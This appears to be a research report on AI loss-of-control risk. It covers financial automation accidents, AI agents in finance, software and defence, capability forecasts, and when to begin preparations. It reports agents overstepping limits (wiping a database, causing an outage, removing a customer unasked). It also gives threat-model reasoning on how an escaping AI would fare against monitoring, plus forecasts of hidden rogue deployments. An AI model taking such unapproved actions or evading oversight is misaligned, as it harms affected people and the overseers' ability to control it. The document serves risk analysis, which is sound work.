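| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

Traders who profit from price differences spread the fall from one market to another. They bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that disruption was widespread within minutes. He also thought there was no single culprit, since buyers had been disappearing before the program started.

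The worst 15 seconds passed too quickly for anyone to follow and intervene. In the stock market, people did have time to think, but for a while this made matters worse. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after sudden price moves so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many sensibly stopped trading. With so many buyers gone, the remaining sell orders went through at absurd prices. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only a few companies' shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

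So returning control to people is not always safe. Each firm paused trading to protect itself, but when the firms all did so, they removed the buyers everyone relied on. The exchange's five-second pause worked better because it applied to everyone trading the E-Mini. According to IFM (2011), a financial-markets institute, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. That gave buyers a chance to return before the price fell further.

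Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In May 2012 it approved price bands that stop a share from trading too far from its recent price (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*).

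The SEC also changed the rules for halting the whole market. The rules dated from 1988, and before the change the smallest fall that triggered a halt was 10%. The new thresholds were 7%, 13% and 20%, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The main indices fell by roughly 9% at the worst point on 6 May, which was too little to trigger a halt under the old rules but would probably have triggered one under the new rules.

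### Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012

Two months after those changes, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It included Power Peg, an old function Knight no longer used. Knight wrote a new function to replace Power Peg and gave it the same on/off signal. That signal would therefore start Power Peg on any computer that still held the old code.

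| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code in place |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new code on seven of eight servers and misses the last; nobody checks |
| 1 August, from 8:01 am | Knight's system sends staff 97 emails that mention Power Peg; nobody acts on them |
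| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server keeps sending orders that customers have already had filled |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then make the same mistake |
| After about 45 minutes | Knight stops sending the orders |

Customers had placed only 212 orders. Knight's computers turned these into about 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order, and left the firm with roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

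Knight's staff were slow mostly because of the firm's tools and procedures, rather than the limits of human reflexes. Senior employees saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not show the firm's limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the positions appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm also had not told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and their repair made the problem worse.

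No automatic safeguard stopped the losses. Knight itself eventually stopped sending the orders, and the off switch would also have worked at 9:31. OpenAI's staff also left a test running in June 2026 that they could have stopped.

The SEC already had a rule to prevent a repetition. Since July 2011 it had required brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset limit, and Knight had certified its own compliance in March 2012. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under that rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, linked its limits to its orders and responded to incidents. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed only the system involved.

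Both accidents support the infrastructure view's claim that an ordinary fault can do great damage in a fast, connected system. They also show the claim's limits, because most share prices recovered within half an hour in 2010 and Knight's loss was about a third of the $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control. Regulators then added automatic safeguards or enforced existing ones. A safeguard that halts trading at a set price works whether a simple program or an advanced agent caused the fall, so finance is better prepared for AI agents than it would have been without these accidents.

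### AI agents in finance

In the spring of 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

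By November central bankers were giving more specific warnings. The committee warned that if many agents at different institutions responded to similar information, they could make market swings larger and cash harder to obtain (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). Jonathan Hall, one of its members, said that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026)).

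Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that AI agents could speed up bank runs by moving customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. He also said that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data might all react alike (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)). As an invented example, suppose a bank keeps a tenth of its deposits in cash. If worried customers withdraw 1% of deposits a day, the bank has ten days to find more money, but if their agents move 20% in an hour, it has 30 minutes. The bank has less time even if the same number of people want their money back.

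Every AI agent in such a bank run could be doing exactly what its owner wanted, so the bank could fail even if all the agents were well aligned. Each owner could stop their own agent but would have no reason to, since whoever leaves a failing bank last may lose money. Limits on how fast deposits can move might help, much as trading pauses do, though they would delay people who needed their money urgently.

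These are all warnings about what might happen, and none describes a loss that agents have caused. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person to approve every agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic" (FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The flash crash supports her view, since a person could not have approved even a small fraction of the trades made in those 15 seconds.

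Banks also depend on outside technology companies. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns of heavy reliance on a few providers. British law allows the government to have such companies supervised more closely. In April the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, complained that these powers were "sitting unused", and a minister said the government expected to make its first decisions during the year (The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)).

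### Cloud computing and software

AI agents have their widest permissions in software, particularly inside the companies that build them. In the scenario that Carlucci and colleagues studied, coding agents can change an AI company's code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and test its models. A person ordinarily reviews code before the company adopts it. Agents can run commands on a permitted list without asking, but usually need a person's approval for any others. Automated programs monitor the agents, and people examine only a minority of cases in depth.

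Much therefore depends on who writes the list, and Carlucci and colleagues could not find this information in AI companies' public documents. If someone adds one convenient command every week, each addition may look harmless, but after a year the agents could have permissions that nobody would have granted all at once.

The clearest outages and losses traced to AI agents have been in computing. In 2025 an agent wiped a database, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents caused an outage in the company's own systems.

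The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about a much smaller incident in August. An agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it (GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*). The harm was minor, but it fell on someone who had not chosen to use an agent. The directorate advises people to review, approve and monitor what their agents do. This advice is reasonable for someone with one agent and a few bookings, but it conflicts with Breeden's view of what is realistic for a bank with thousands of agents.

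Agents can also do harm by trusting each other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to email, contracts and payments, checking these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's decisions. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. In the records, this looks like a trusted agent's usual work, so nobody notices for some time. The agencies' main remedy is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access it needs. This would limit what the attacker could do after getting in.

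Faults in this sector matter to the others because almost everyone buys software or rents computing. A bank that gives AI agents no permissions may still use a cloud company that gives them some. If the bank's regulator inspected only the AI systems the bank owns, it could miss the one most likely to interrupt the bank's payments.

### Defence and the dispute over Claude

There is little public evidence about military AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list defence among the sectors where AI agents increasingly operate, but do not describe what the agents do there. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues expected that strategic pressure would bring advanced AI into some critical defence uses, and that the threat of losing control could grow significantly within a couple of years. Neither source shows whether an AI agent can fire a weapon without a person's approval.

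A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over control of military AI began when Anthropic sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

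The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's decision still stood in mid-November.

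Both sides want people to control Claude, but they disagree about which people. The armed forces can direct a model and watch what it does for them, but usually only the developer can retrain it. A government has good reason to worry about this, because a company that could change or disable a model during a military operation would have power over that operation, as would anyone who hacked or threatened the company. But if the armed forces used a copy that the developer could not change, they would need someone else who could correct it. Otherwise, their independence from Anthropic would leave them much less able to fix a model that misbehaved.

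The dispute gives some support to the idea that permissions in defence tend to grow, because the government would not let a supplier rule out particular uses. It is weaker evidence that armed forces are giving up human control, because a government can reject a company's restrictions and still impose its own. An officer who refuses to let a contractor decide when a weapon may fire may be just as unwilling to let an AI system decide.

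### What adoption figures leave out

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they did so daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

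These figures are not much use for judging how much harm a fault could do, though they can be cited both by people who expect AI to spread slowly and by people who think it is already everywhere. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as a business that uses AI, and so does a payments company that lets agents move money. The share also counts organisations without regard to their importance. If ERCOT gave an AI agent control of the Texas grid, the national figure would not visibly change, although millions of people would depend on that agent for electricity.

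The figures also miss indirect connections. A hospital that reports no AI use in a survey may still rely on software that AI agents wrote and servers that they maintain. A more useful count would cover the systems in which AI can change something important without a person's approval, and record how long each organisation could operate without AI. CISA already advises infrastructure companies to keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them. Regulators could collect these inventories, but companies would have to keep them secure because they would also help attackers.

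### Which sectors fit the infrastructure view

| Sector | Does AI advise or act? | What a person approves | Fit with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | Older software sometimes acts; language models mostly advise | Most important actions, if companies follow official advice | Weak so far |
| Finance | Older software acts; regulators expect agents to spread | Limits set in advance, not each trade | Partial |
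| Cloud computing and software | Agents act | New code and unlisted commands, usually | Strong |
| Defence | Unclear from public evidence | Unclear from public evidence | Uncertain |

Software fits the view best. Agents there have broad permissions and have already caused outages and damage. Mistakes are also often easiest to reverse in software, since a company with a good backup can restore a database but would have to replace a burnt-out power transformer. This may be why companies have been so willing to experiment with agents there.

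In the financial accidents of 2010 and 2012, faults spread or grew before anyone stopped them. By the spring of 2026, AI agents were not yet in positions where they could cause a similar crisis. Central bankers expect that to change, and firms are under strong pressure to keep up with faster rivals. Finance has automatic brakes that many other sectors lack, but they apply mainly to trading and would not stop the kind of bank run that Barr describes.

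Electricity and water currently provide little support for the view. Official advice is cautious, the equipment is old and varied, and utilities face less competitive pressure to adopt AI quickly. If a serious AI fault reaches the power grid in the next few years, it could well come through a supplier's software or a cloud service. A utility can keep AI agents out of its own control room much more easily than it can check how every supplier uses them.

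## When a serious loss of control is expected

Hardly anyone publishes a date for a serious loss of control. Forecasters usually date something that might lead to one, such as AI taking over the research at an AI company, and readers then treat that as the date of the danger. At least three dates matter: when AI is capable enough to cause a serious loss of control, when people have connected it to enough important systems, and when oversight has fallen too far behind to catch a failure in time. These could be decades apart. A very capable model might spend years inside a company that watches it closely, while a power company could already put a mediocre one in charge of its switching equipment.

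Most published dates are about capability, because forecasters have years of measurements there that they can extend into the future.

### How long a task AI can complete

The measurements that forecasters extend most often are METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had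 mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, then before March 2030 agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold a year before 2024.

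An eight-hour task is a day's work, and a 167-hour task is about a month's. The number of doublings between them is:

log₂(167 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.4

Going from a time horizon of eight hours to one of a month's work would take about 31 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, or 18 months if it doubled every four. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Models therefore passed eight hours around the start of 2026 and would reach a month's work in the middle of 2027 at the faster pace, or in the summer of 2028 at the slower one.

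These dates are less certain than the arithmetic behind them. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, so all but the first of the 4.4 doublings are beyond what it could measure well at the time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 was barely better than its predecessor, and at the upper end it could already do more than a week's work.

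Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was easier to achieve than it looks on METR's graph, and a trend line drawn through it could make later doublings look easier than they are.

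METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

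### Why task length does not measure the power to escape

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR says that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not do every job, and the graph is an even poorer guide to whether AI could escape human control.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and nobody tries to stop the agent. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. An agent escaping control would have to deal with people who change passwords, disconnect machines and investigate odd behaviour, and it might not know which of its actions they had noticed.

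METR's tests also don't penalize an agent for failing, whereas a failed break-in can set off an alarm. Suppose an escape needed ten steps and an agent had an 80% chance of completing each. If any failure ended the attempt, the agent would succeed about 11% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, it would succeed about 66% of the time. The agent is equally capable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how closely people are watching.

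Time horizons can also understate the danger. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, which is sensible for measuring difficulty. But a swarm of AI agents that breaks into a thousand computers is doing that kind of work, and none of the agents needs a long time horizon.

The skills needed for an escape probably fall on both sides of the gap that METR found in November. It is usually clear at once whether an exploit has worked, so companies can train models on hacking much as they do on coding. Deceiving a suspicious person for months is much harder to practise and score. AI may therefore become able to break into systems well before it can stay hidden in them.

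### AI that improves AI

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how well machines can design better machines. The strongest recent evidence on this comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval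 of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not include all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's conclusion deserves considerable weight because METR had access to this evidence,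 but outsiders cannot check most of it.

Future progress depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the old pace, it would make four years' worth of progress in two years, but if the pace itself doubled every year, it would make nearly nine years' worth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the evidence similarly, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or researchers may hit bottlenecks. One year of faster progress is weak evidence of how long the acceleration will last.

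Faster progress also does not mean that present models are very dangerous. On the same day in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

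### Dates for automated AI research

OpenAI said in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a neutral forecast, and OpenAI has reasons to sound ambitious to investors and recruits. But it also controls much of the money and computing power its success depends on, and it had just announced that it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern".

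The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives more detailed dates. Its forecasts used to rely on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026 the group therefore preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once AI made coding 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so would reach that level in about May 2028.

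The date depends a good deal on how much AI is assumed to speed up work already. Anthropic's employees estimated in the spring that AI made them four times as fast, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up of at most 1.2 times, which would push the date back to about May 2029. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

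METR's assessment of Anthropic then led the forecasters to bring their dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

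| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Assumes that progress does not speed up further |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | Employees may exaggerate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | Leaves out any speed-up from automation |
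| Extend the speed-up gained with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Adjust the group's full model to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model had considered that estimate very unlikely |

The methods agree fairly closely, but several rely on the same data about the same company, so they confirm each other less than five independent studies would. The last row is especially hard to reconcile with an earlier forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its former rate, but in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The model may have been badly wrong about how AI speeds up research, or METR's estimate may be too high, which would make the new dates too early.

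Their forecasts have also changed. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but a date that moves by more than a year in one update could easily do so again.

### The case for later dates

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that these forecasts rely on benchmarks and that AI does much worse on ordinary work. He compares time horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

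A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Even if performance on OpenAI's internal work improved as quickly as performance on METR's tasks, it would lag by 20 months at one doubling every four months, or by about three years at one every seven months. Naam argues that the gap is growing because performance on the internal work is improving more slowly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) supports part of this. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks without help, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models. The overall figure was 23% in March, so progress on real work has not been slow. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

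Epoch AI found similar limits when it tried six models, including the two strongest, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* This is good evidence against the claim that AI can already replace most office workers. It is weaker evidence against AI soon speeding up AI research, since a company can benefit greatly from an assistant it would not hire as an employee.

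Some people expect full automation to take decades. Erdil, whose median date is 2040, still gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. That chance matters as well as the median to someone deciding whether to prepare.

### When AI will run infrastructure

There are very few forecasts of when people will give AI control of power grids, payments or weapons. The closest are from Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect widespread use of AI to take decades, and Stix and colleagues, who expect a greater threat from AI in defence in a couple of years. The Bank of England's warning about finance describes a trend but gives no date.

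One reason for the shortage is that nobody publishes a regular count of how many operators let AI act without approval, so forecasters have no trend to extend. The timing also depends on decisions by regulators, insurers and a few large companies, and on unforeseeable accidents, such as a single blackout caused by AI that could delay its adoption by years.

Forecasters could still ask whether, before 2030, a grid operator with more than a million customers will let a general-purpose model open and close circuits without approval. They could also ask whether a large bank will let AI agents move customers' deposits without asking the customers. Answers to a dozen such questions would be more useful for judging the infrastructure view than another estimate of when AI will be able to do a month's programming.

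AI companies are an exception, because their agents already have wide permissions. Once AI could do all the research at such a company, managers would be under strong pressure to let it. AI may therefore become capable enough and connected enough at almost the same time there, though the two could be decades apart at a water company.

### When oversight will fall behind

The forecasts most relevant to oversight are about the next year. The clearest examples are Cotra's forecast of six months for hidden rogue deployments and Amodei's of 6 to 12 months for a vast botnet. Both are informed judgements about what agents could do and are not based on a measured trend in how often people fail to catch them.

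Some evidence suggests that evaluators are already struggling to keep up. METR published its conclusion about Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. If the pace kept rising, an evaluator that always took 16 weeks would describe models further and further behind the newest ones. METR's tests also became unreliable for the strongest models in May, and Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

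None of this establishes when oversight will have fallen too far behind, because that depends on how dangerous the unchecked models are and how much companies spend on checking them, and both could change quickly. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right about that and about 2027, the date could be very close, but that conclusion depends on two uncertain judgements.

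### Asking experts about loss of control itself

Some surveys have asked about loss of control directly, though usually without asking when it might happen. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause such an outcome in any way.

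These answers cannot both be right, because extinction caused by AI in any way includes extinction caused by people losing control of it. The difference suggests that the answers depend partly on the wording of the question. The survey's dates have the same problem. The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the equivalent date for every occupation at 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date is almost 70 years later.

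In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to discuss their reasons, but neither persuaded the other.

Both studies predate the models and incidents of 2026. Their questions were also about outcomes as bad as extinction, so their results provide little information about a limited loss of control that does tens of billions of dollars in damage and ends after a month. This is a serious gap because governments would have to respond to such an event, and it may be much more likely than the outcomes studied.

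### How well past forecasts have done

Early forecasters often expected advanced AI too soon. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a person could do.

By 2016 many experts were much more cautious in their forecasts. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the field's main American association when they expected superintelligence, defined as an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. No such AI had appeared when the ten years ended in September 2026, so the fellows have not been proved wrong, and most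 of their answers cannot be tested until 2041.

Etzioni's data were sounder than the conclusion he drew from them. He titled his article on the survey *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, but he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply that people can worry about something they expect to be decades away.

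Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

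Cotra made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under roughly 15 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

Even the forecasters who expected very fast progress overestimated it in some respects and underestimated it in others. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and that China had not consolidated its AI projects as it had in the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario.

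This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress that have not changed since 2024, but a weaker reason to move forecasts of danger forward by the same amount. Todd scored predictions about benchmarks and revenue, and people who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have underestimated how fast companies would improve their safeguards. Superforecasters were wrong about revenue, which does not show that 0.38% is too low but does weaken any argument that relies mainly on their reputation.

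Nobody has a track record of forecasting serious losses of control, because none has happened. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of one each year and another thinks there is a 0.05% chance. The first forecaster's estimate implies a 90% chance of two years passing without one, and the second's implies a 99.9% chance. Two such years would therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

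### How the dates fit together

| What the forecast is about | Who made it | Forecast | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR, March 2025 | Many software tasks that take days or weeks, before March 2030 | A doubling every seven months |
| Capability | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| Capability | OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Company goal |
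| Capability | Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, median 2040 | Personal estimate |
| Capability | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI better at every task, 50% by 2047 | Survey of researchers |
| Connection | Stix and colleagues, November 2025 | Greater threat from defence uses within a couple of years | Strategic pressure |
| Connection | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Widespread use in decades | History of earlier technologies |
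| Oversight | Cotra, 2026 | Agents able to keep a rogue deployment hidden within six months | The July attack |
| Extinction caused by AI | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 0.38% or 3% by 2100 | Superforecasters and AI experts |

If AI had to be capable enough, connected enough and poorly enough overseen to cause a serious loss of control, this could not happen until it met all three conditions. Someone who expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027 but AI-run power grids only in 2045 might then feel safe until 2045.

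That would be a mistake if the dates affect each other. An AI system that could break into a power company would not have to wait for the company to connect it. Faster AI research would also leave evaluators less time to examine each model. So an early date for capability could bring the other two forward. This is most likely inside AI companies, where agents already have wide permissions. Forecasts of automated AI research therefore matter most for the route to a loss of control that Cotra describes.

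They matter much less for an ordinary infrastructure fault, which a model no more capable than today's could cause. When that danger arises depends mainly on decisions by operators and regulators, and almost nobody is forecasting those decisions.

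## How early people should start to prepare

Most preparations for a serious loss of control take time to work, so people deciding when to start should consider how likely it is to happen before those preparations are ready, rather than only within the next year. If preparations take three years, for example, people who start today will not have full protection until three years from now, and people who wait until the danger is obvious will still be three years away from it. A chance of slightly over 5% a year might seem too low to justify hurrying, but it amounts to 15% over those three years.

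L varies greatly between measures. Within a week, an AI company could give its night staff the authority to stop a test. New rules take much longer, even after an accident. The SEC approved price bands for shares two years after the flash crash. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimates that making computer security strong enough to contain AI robustly will probably take years.

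### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that preparations take three years and cost $2 billion, and that there is a 15% chance of a loss of control within that time. Suppose also that a loss of control would do $100 billion of harm, and that finished preparations would avert half of it. If the loss of control is equally likely to happen at any point in the three years, and the preparations advance steadily, they will on average be half finished when it happens and avert a quarter of the harm.

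Value of starting now = chance × harm × share averted − cost

= 0.15 × $100 billion × 0.25 − $2 billion = $1.75 billion

Starting now is worthwhile, even though there is only a 15% chance that anything will happen in those three years. If that chance fell below 8%, the preparations would cost more than they saved. Other changes can also reverse the conclusion.

| What changes | Average harm averted | Cost | Start now? |
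|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.75 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| The chance is 5% | $1.25 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The harm is $50 billion | $1.9 billion | $2 billion | No, narrowly |
| The preparations cost $5 billion | $3.75 billion | $5 billion | No |
| There is a 50% chance of preparing for the wrong danger | $1.9 billion | $2 billion | No, narrowly |
| The chance is 5% and the harm is $1 trillion | $12.5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

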